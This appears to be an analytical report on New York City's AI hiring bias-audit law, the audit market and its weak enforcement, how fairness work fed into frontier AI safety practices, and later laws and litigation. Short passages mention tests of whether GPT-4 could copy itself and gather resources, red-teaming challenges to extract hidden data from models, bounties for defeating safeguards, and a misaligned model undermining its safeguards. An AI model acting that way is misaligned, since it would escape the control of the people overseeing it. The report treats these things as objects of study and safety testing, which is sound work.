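Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.80, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. Both can be true because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.80, 56% of audits would contain at least one. Some low ratios come from very small groups. But employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish, so the reports can't show how fair hiring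 tools in the city are overall.

Missing data is a bigger problem. Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for most of them. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the missing applicants belonged to it:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

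Here n is the number of known applicants in the group, s is the number of them selected, and x is the number of applicants with missing data. In an example in the city's rules, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. White applicants had the highest selection rate, 52%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If all 250 unknown applicants were Black, the ratio could range from 0.51, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all.

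In this extreme case, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If they are spread across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.80. An audit with a lot of missing data therefore can't rule out adverse impact, even if every published ratio is at least 0.80.

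Auditors may use test data if there are too few real records. The rules require only an explanation of where the test data came from. Test data appeared in 16% of reports. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither result measures how the tool treats real applicants.

Most reports used real records, but readers often couldn't tell how many came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group carried out every audit in which Gerchick and colleagues found such duplicates. Pooling records from several employers is lawful and may explain the duplicates, but an applicant who looks up JetBlue's audit may learn very little about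 JetBlue's own hiring.

The auditors also disagreed about how to do a simple calculation. By definition, no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did, usually because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. Two auditors can therefore get different ratios from the same data.

Some sellers claimed much more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most of the demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

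Other auditors wanted broader audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who have published audits under the law, sets out criteria for judging whether a system meets its requirements. It argues that mathematical measures alone are not enough to understand the effects of bias or prevent discrimination. Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on the rules and audit firms' experiences. According to Gerchick and colleagues' account, auditors struggled to get the data they needed and worried that loose wording would let bad actors choose convenient results. Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and the law's restriction to race and sex.

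### Two complaints in two years

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly enforces consumer law, is also responsible for Local Law 144. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the department's approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints.

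On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, Hoodline (2026) reported. One reason may be that the complaint system hardly worked. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them the employer is using it.

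The department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

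No formal proceeding has established the 17 potential violations. They also can't show how common violations are among employers in general, because the department took the 32 companies from lists compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which covered only employers that had already published audits. Employers that had published nothing are the most likely to have skipped the audit.

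The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more technical advice and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The Comptroller found that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, though Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no such power.

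### New leadership in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department (DCWP). Levine's early priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel (Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*). The action DCWP announced for job seekers early that year concerned illegal fees charged by employment agencies.

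Attention to AI grew later. In May a council member introduced a bill for an AI watchdog office that would take complaints and recommend enforcement. In the autumn Levine gave a speech on the city's AI strategy that emphasised existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

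The department is therefore better able to enforce Local Law 144 than it was in 2025, but there is little evidence that it has begun. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study, and the initiatives that the law firms describe in 2026 don't include one. In August 2026 DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page gave instructions for reporting a missing audit, summary or notice, and still said that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023.

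### The market that resulted

After the law passed, Carter Ledyard's *New York City's Algorithmic Hiring Law* predicted that a "cottage industry" of bias auditors might emerge. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues could identify 11 auditors. Three firms had produced more than half of the audit reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group had each produced 20%, or about nine reports, and BABL AI had produced 16%, or about seven. Their shares of revenue may differ. Some employers probably bought audits and never posted them, which would make the true number of audits higher.

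None of these studies reports what auditors charged or how often vendors paid instead of employers. Even at an assumed $50,000 each, the 44 reports would have brought in $2.2 million over 16 months, divided among 11 firms. The rules make it easy for vendors to pay. In the city's example, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. If 20 customers can share one analysis, the auditor may make one sale instead of 20.

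A fixed calculation is also easy to automate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how Eticas collected audits published under the law and built software, ITACA_144, to run the required tests. Automation should make compliance cheaper, but it also makes it harder to charge much for the minimum audit. In 2022 O'Neil feared that a precise legal definition of an audit would be too narrow. Under New York's definition, an auditor can meet the law's requirements without examining whether the tool predicts who will do good work.

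The timing supports the claim that the mandate created demand. Holistic AI and BABL AI were already in business, but nobody needed an annual audit in New York's format before the law required one. It is harder to establish why employers bought audits, because Gerchick and colleagues counted only reports that mentioned the law, and some of the employers behind those reports might have paid for an audit anyway. There is also no comparison with similar employers in a city without such a law.

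Auditors got less repeat business than an annual requirement would suggest. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, but 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have published later or somewhere else. Employers that published again almost always used the same auditor, so a firm that won a client early had a good chance of keeping it.

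Tougher enforcement could bring more work to auditors and lawyers. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, end their account of the Comptroller's findings by inviting employers to contact the firm about audits. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits, to find and fix gaps before the city finds them. The law was meant to make bias audits public, but it may also increase demand for reviews that legal privilege can keep confidential.

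## 2019 to 2026: What safety practice took from fairness work

New York's law produced only a small market for bias audits, but fairness work could have shaped AI safety without a large market. Leading AI companies now publish a long document with each new model, review the model's risks before release, and invite outsiders to attack it. Fairness researchers had proposed or tried versions of all these practices by 2021. The similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because both fields borrowed from aviation, medicine and computer security. Stronger evidence would be a company crediting the earlier work, or people or contracts moving from one field to the other.

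### From model cards to system cards

The best-supported link between fairness work and safety practice is in the documents that companies publish with new models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Fairness was a central motive for the proposal. The paper cited Joy Buolamwini's discovery that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and noted that such errors came to light only after the systems were in use.

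A model card was supposed to give results for each group and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs. The judges noted that it hired many women and many Black people, and reasoned that it could not have discriminated against Black women.

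OpenAI took up the idea early, releasing the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019 with a card that credited the proposal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, runs to 30 pages before its references. A footnote names model cards and system cards as the document's inspiration, citing Mitchell and colleagues, a 2022 post in which Meta introduced system cards, and OpenAI's own account of the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2. A system card covers both a model and the product around it, including the rules for users and the monitoring for abuse.

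Safety practice also adopted some of the vocabulary of fairness work. The 12 risks that OpenAI examined include "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service". These are fairness researchers' terms for demeaning portrayals, unfair denial of opportunities, and products that work worse for some groups.

The footnote is good evidence of where the format came from, but it doesn't show that companies would have published nothing otherwise. In February 2019, OpenAI had already held back the full GPT-2 model and written publicly about how people might misuse it.

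Anthropic called its early documents "model cards" and switched to "system card" in 2025. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card for Anthropic's November 2026 models section by section. The table compares the card's main headings with the nine in the 2019 template.

| 2019 template | Anthropic's card, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model details; training data | Kept, in an opening summary of training |
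| Metrics; evaluation data | Kept in substance, within the section on each risk |
| Intended use | Largely replaced by tests against the company's usage policy |
| Factors; quantitative analyses (results by group and combination of groups) | Dropped as main headings; bias is one topic under "Safeguards and harmlessness" |
| Ethical considerations | Divided among several sections |
| Caveats and recommendations | Spread through the discussion of results |
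| No equivalent | Catastrophic-risk tests, cyberattacks, safety of AI agents, alignment risk, model welfare |

Model welfare concerns whether the AI system itself could have interests that matter morally. The catastrophic-risk tests follow Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases a model's safeguards on its dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows how little space fairness now takes up. Its summary of "Safeguards and harmlessness" reports on child safety, mental health, election integrity and political even-handedness. It mentions bias tests but gives no results by race or sex. The summary explains in some detail why Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, a judgement that affects which safeguards the company must apply. Besides helping customers decide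 whether a model suits a task, which was the main use of the 2019 card, the 2026 card defends the company's decision to release the model.

The technology explains part of the change. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated their template with a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Each does one task, and people can usually agree on the right answer, so a developer can calculate, for example, a false positive rate for older women. A general-purpose chatbot does thousands of tasks, many without a single right answer. But its developer could still test some of them, such as résumé screening, by race and sex, so the technology doesn't fully explain why results for demographic groups no longer have a heading.

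The newer cards also describe safeguards that a card for a bare model would leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model sold in two forms, with Fable having extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly begin with safeguards and monitoring, then turn to misuse of the model for weapons and cyberattacks.

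Elsewhere the original model card format survived with fewer changes. Margaret Mitchell joined the model-sharing site Hugging Face after Google dismissed her, and co-wrote its guide to model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on the site. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out evaluation and limitations, which readers need to judge fairness. When the researchers added detailed cards to models with poor cards or none, downloads rose moderately. This gives developers a commercial reason to write cards even if no law requires them.

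*“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) proposes replacing the "ethical considerations" heading with trustworthiness and risk management, the terms that government standards use. It also repeats a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. The concern applies at least as much to a system card written for specialists. Outside experts have begun to check these documents. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were. It did not test the models.

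### Google's internal audit framework

Several of the same researchers also designed a way for companies to audit their own systems before release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides the audit into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and illustrates it with an imaginary company whose photo booths take a picture when someone smiles.

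In scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could affect. In mapping, they interview the engineers and list possible failures. They find that the booth may not work for autistic customers or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. They then collect the product's documents, including a model card, and write any that are missing. In testing, they try to make the system fail. In reflection, they weigh the results against the company's stated principles and plan repairs. They may also advise abandoning the product.

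The list of failures comes from a safety-engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. In a common version, engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Suppose the missed smiles score 4, 5 and 8, for a total of 160, and blurred photographs score 2, 7 and 1, for a total of 14. The company should deal with the missed smiles first, even though blurring is more frequent, because customers report blurred pictures at once, while those whose smiles are missed may leave without complaining.

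Frontier AI companies also assess risks and collect documents before a release, but this resemblance alone does not show that they took the practice from fairness work. Raji and colleagues say that they borrowed from other industries. Aerospace supplied checklists and failure analysis. Medical-device makers supplied the design history file, a continuous record of how a product was developed, and finance supplied the practice of giving internal auditors free access to staff and records. An AI company that hired an aerospace engineer could have arrived at much the same procedure without reading their paper.

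The paper's influence on writing about audits is easier to establish. Verma and colleagues cite it when they explain how internal audits improve an AI product, and they consider these audits relevant to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems such as hiring tools. They add that outsiders rarely trust internal audits, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

Raji and colleagues had identified the opposite weakness in outside audits, which can usually test only a model's outputs because companies protect the training data and unfinished versions as trade secrets. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company, are meant to combine an internal auditor's access with an outsider's independence. The 2020 framework instead had employees do the audit and leave documents that outsiders could check later.

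### Bias bounties and public red-teaming

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, recommended bounties for bias and safety problems. In August 2021 Rumman Chowdhury's team at Twitter held a bias bounty at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Twitter gave entrants its photo-cropping software and said the security community's methods had inspired the contest.

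Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500. He gradually altered artificial faces and found that the image-cropping software favoured those he made younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. Roya Pakzad won third prize for showing that it favoured English text over Arabic. OpenAI later named Pakzad among the outside testers it thanked for examining GPT-4, so at least one entrant went from a bias contest to safety testing a frontier model.

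OpenAI called those tests red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It took its definition of the term from Brundage's 2020 report. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 experts in subjects from fairness and alignment to chemistry and nuclear risks. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that were already prominent in universities and AI companies.

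Chowdhury's career is the clearest personal link between the fairness market and this kind of work. After working at Accenture, then the audit firm Parity, then Twitter, Chowdhury co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. In August 2023, with White House support, it helped the AI Village and the non-profit SeedAI run a much larger event at the DEF CON convention. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested language models from eight companies, choosing from 21 challenges such as extracting a hidden credit-card number or getting a model to produce false or discriminatory statements.

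The event had the same venue as Twitter's bias bounty contest and shared an organiser with it, so it may well descend from that contest. It can't be the source of red-teaming inside AI companies, because OpenAI had begun recruiting testers a year earlier. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, also presented the event as a way to adapt bug bounties and live hacking contests to AI.

Safety contracts also drew only partly on fairness work. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence worked with a Singapore government agency on what they called an AI safety red-teaming challenge, in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for cultural bias. This was fairness work, almost unchanged, under a safety label. By contrast, Anthropic's 2024 bounty drew on the older security industry, which fairness work had also used. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that reliably defeated a model's safeguards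 on subjects such as biological weapons, and Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, the security company whose platform Twitter had used for its bias bounty.

### One risk process for bias and safety

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered. The framework is voluntary and organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer with a hiring tool might assign responsibility for it, identify the applicants it affects, measure impact ratios, and then change or withdraw it. An AI laboratory could follow the same steps for a model that gives advice on viruses.

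NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists safety, security and the management of harmful bias among the qualities of a trustworthy system. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI names 12 risks, including harmful bias and easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because the framework treated fairness and safety together from the start, it is better evidence that the two had a common origin in government than that safety practitioners borrowed from fairness practitioners. But NIST's earlier work on bias, such as its 2019 tests of face-recognition software and its 2022 guide to bias in AI, did feed into the framework.

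ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI risks, and they can seek certification under it. It lists fairness and safety among the objectives they may set. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, so a frontier AI company can now buy the same kind of audit as a hiring-software vendor.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) explains that the certificate confirms that an organisation has a management system that conforms to the standard, with policies, assigned responsibilities and records. It doesn't establish how any AI system behaves. A company could document everything properly and still use a biased hiring model, which the management audit would not detect. The same must be true of a model that deceives its users. Brown has a commercial interest in this argument as the founder of BABL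 AI, which sells audits of system behaviour, but the limit is also clear from what the standard covers.

Researchers disagreed about whether bias and catastrophic risk both deserved attention. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful models, citing risks that included loss of control. Gebru, Mitchell and two of their co-authors replied that regulators should deal with the harm AI companies were already doing. NIST's framework could accommodate both concerns, so the argument had little visible effect there. Government decisions in 2025 had more effect. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework.

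### Practices that began elsewhere

Fairness work had little influence on tests for dangerous capabilities. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, worried that an advanced model might escape human control, and asked what abilities it would need to do so. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. OpenAI reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this. The testing group later became an independent organization called METR. Mowshowitz lists a METR report on capabilities as part of Anthropic's November 2026 card.

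A capability test also differs from a bias audit, which examines ordinary use, because it is meant to find the most a model can do. One success in a hundred attempts may therefore matter more than the 99 failures. Testers give the model tools and better instructions because a weak attempt would make it look safer than it is.

Safety cases have an even older origin. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators have long asked for them, and aviation authorities use them too. Anthropic researchers published sketches of safety cases for future models in 2024, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) has a core argument and eight numbered claims. One claim, supported by four smaller ones, is that severe, pervasive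 misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Others concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the model were misaligned anyway.

Such arguments depend on how their claims affect one another. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 2%, and safeguards fail 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2%. But a misaligned model might work against the safeguards. If that raised their failure rate to 50%, the combined chance would be 1%, five times as high. A bias auditor rarely has to reason like this, because the auditor can count decisions that have already happened.

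The most developed plan for auditing frontier companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), takes most of its models from other industries. It points to financial auditors, companies considering a takeover, penetration testers (security specialists hired to break into a client's systems), and laboratories that test consumer products. All of these see confidential information under agreed terms. Its proposed "auditor of auditors" is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees financial auditors, and its four levels of assurance show readers how far to trust an audit. The paper's summary does not name bias audits as a model.

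Some traces of fairness research appear in the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, who warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. Raji and colleagues had used the term six years earlier, quoting fairness researchers who objected to judging software apart from its social setting. One of those researchers, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, resigned from HireVue's advisory board. The 2026 paper's summary includes the term without attribution, and the context an auditor might overlook is now the company's whole organisation rather than the software's social setting. The paper's 48 authors include Rishi Bommasani, who studied bias in the pymetrics hiring data. The institutions they list include none of the firms that dominated New York's bias-audit market.

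### What the commercial market supplied

Company researchers did most of the fairness work that has a credible link to safety practice, and their employers paid them for other reasons. The table lists who developed each practice separately from the evidence connecting it to AI safety.

| Safety practice | Closest fairness work | Who developed that work | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Model cards | Mostly Google researchers | Strong: OpenAI credits them |
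| Review before release | Internal audit framework | Mostly Google researchers | Weak: resemblance, with shared engineering sources |
| Public red-teaming | Bias bounty | Twitter's in-house team | Good: same organiser and venue, though security came first |
| Risk-management standards | Work on bias at NIST | Government researchers | Good, but joint from the start |
| Dangerous-capability tests | None close | – | None found |
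| Safety cases | None close | – | None found |
| Frontier AI audits | Paid bias audits | Audit firms and universities | Weak: a shared term and a co-author |

Chowdhury ran a commercial audit firm, Parity, but only for some months, and designed the bias bounty later as a Twitter employee. In this case the market contributed experience, which is hard to measure. Public red-teaming lets some of the people a system affects take part, as Chowdhury had wanted Parity's audits to do.

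BABL AI claims a more direct influence. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits, which cover the algorithms that recommend and remove content. According to Brown, BABL AI helped persuade the European Commission to model the audits on ISAE 3000, an accounting standard for checking non-financial claims. This is the firm's own account. If it is right, a company from the fairness market helped shape a large compulsory audit scheme, though the method it contributed came from accounting.

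The standard requires an independent practitioner to compare a claim with suitable criteria and give an opinion that others can rely on. A practitioner can audit a claim that selection rates stay within a stated tolerance, but "the system is fair" is too vague. Brown reports that in the first platform audits, large accounting firms could check whether a platform had followed its procedures, but there were hardly any agreed criteria for how its algorithms should behave. Bias auditors would recognise this gap, and frontier auditors face a similar one, since a claim that a model is "aligned" is at least as vague as a claim that it is fair.

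Brundage and colleagues propose terms for frontier audits that also resemble those in the pymetrics contract. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry, and companies could correct factual errors but not control the conclusions. Financial auditing has similar rules, though, and that is the comparison the 2026 paper makes.

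Technical differences limit how much a bias-audit firm can reuse. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, put fairness audits and tests for deception in one framework. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: access to the model's internal workings, the number of queries, and the size of the auditing network. The fairness task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

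gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person, A is the person's group, and E is the average. More queries helped more than inside access did, because larger samples reduce sampling error. If a model approves about half of each group, the estimated gap between the groups' approval rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 decisions per group and 0.7 with 10,000.

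Inside access was decisive in the second task, detecting whether a developer had cheated an auditor by swapping a model's real answer for another one. In the third, detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer made the crucial difference, while more data and a larger auditing network helped modestly. Goyal and colleagues ran the first two tasks on small artificial classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for commercial systems. But the broad contrast fits what the two trades have asked for. New York's auditors struggled to get enough records that listed race and sex, a problem that access to the model's internals would not have solved. An auditor looking for deception needs that access, which the bias-audit firms' usual clients, employers using another company's software, often could not provide.

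## 2024 to 2026: Legal requirements shrink and vendors are bought

Few of the bias auditors' skills carried over to frontier AI, but broader fairness laws could still have brought them more of their usual customers. Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024. The law covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required anyone developing or deploying such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

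According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, a deployer could have shown reasonable care under the repealed act by running a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework. It would also have had to assess each system's impact. A company could do both with its own staff, so the act offered less business to independent auditors than to consultants and sellers of AI governance platforms.

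### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act but said he had reservations, and the legislature later delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. CFO Dive reports that xAI called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI also argued the act violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that the Justice Department moved to join the case.

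On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The state's attorney general also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, about six weeks before the original act was due to take effect.

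| Subject | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Duty on developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Duty on deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Duty on deployers | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Mandatory | Removed |
| Public website statement | Mandatory | Removed |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Mandatory | Kept in simpler form |
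| Notice to people that a tool is in use | Mandatory | Kept, with less detail |
| Ways to challenge a decision | Mandatory | Kept: correction of data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Contracts that shift discrimination liability to the other party | Not banned | Void in most cases |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require an employer that uses software to rank job candidates to post a notice saying so. If the employer rejects someone partly because of a low rank, it must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days and tell the applicant how to ask for the tool's name, its developer and the types of data it used. The applicant can correct false information, such as a wrong employment date, but not the score itself. If a person reviews the decision, that person must have the authority to overturn it and may not simply defer to the software. These rights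 could help an applicant who was ranked wrongly, but they would not reveal whether the tool rejects Black applicants or women more often, because that takes data on many applicants.

Goodwin and EPIC disagree about how much the new law covers. Goodwin points out that it drops exemptions for banks and applies to any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which is probably a lower bar than before. EPIC says many likely users are exempt. The text supports Goodwin on banks, but it also exempts most health-care providers except when they make employment decisions, and it treats insurers as compliant if they fall under an existing state law on algorithms.

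Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing legal action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City had given no new resources to the enforcers of its bias-audit law.

The provisions on liability may matter more to companies that sell testing. If someone sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law over a decision that a tool influenced, the court will divide fault between the tool's developer and its deployer, such as an employer. If the court awards $1 million and finds the developer 60% at fault, the developer owes $600,000 and can't use a contract to shift that amount to the employer. Goodwin argues that both sides may therefore adopt the testing and governance measures that the legislature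 stopped requiring, to show that they took care.

That is plausible, but Goodwin advises companies on such matters. The new law also gives developers a reason not to test, because they must disclose "known" limitations and risks, so a developer that has never compared results between groups has less to disclose than one that has tested and found a gap. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

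### The federal government withdraws and the EU waits

The federal retreat began a year earlier, on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC also deleted its guidance on how to assess adverse impact from hiring algorithms. The guidance had given vendors and lawyers an official text to show customers.

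The immediate loss of enforcement was limited. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case against an employer's use of AI and had only supported a private plaintiff. Employers had therefore been buying protection against federal AI lawsuits that had not yet been filed, and it's hard to know how many of them had taken the threat seriously.

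The European Union postponed its rules but kept them. Under the AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks, check their data and document how the system works. These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline (Cooley gives the date). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates:

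- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products

The delay came partly because companies lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the act too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because they mainly give the EU more time. That is fairly good news for sellers of compliance software, since their customers still have a deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also make some fairness work easier by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. New York's auditors had struggled throughout with a lack of data on race and sex.

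The demand that EU rules eventually create may not go to outside auditors, though, because the AI Act lets providers of hiring tools meet its main requirement by assessing their own compliance.

### What still creates liability

Private plaintiffs can still sue under the laws that federal agencies have stopped enforcing in this way. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. In May 2025 the court let other applicants over 40 join his age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

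The judge, Rita Lin, has since made several rulings that concern every vendor. On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, even for applicants from other states, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable. Lin then refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* case page.

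No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company says they look only at qualifications. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a figure from court filings of about 1.1 billion applications rejected through Workday's software. That figure counts applications rather than people, and many of the applications may never have passed through an AI feature.

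This is now central to Workday's defence. In filings of 10 November 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. Of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups.

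The first point could seriously narrow the case. The second is weaker, since most job applications end in rejection or silence, and a biased tool would change how often that happens to each group. Nobody in the case has yet measured this by age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages. New York's bias audits would not help either, since the law behind them does not cover age. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

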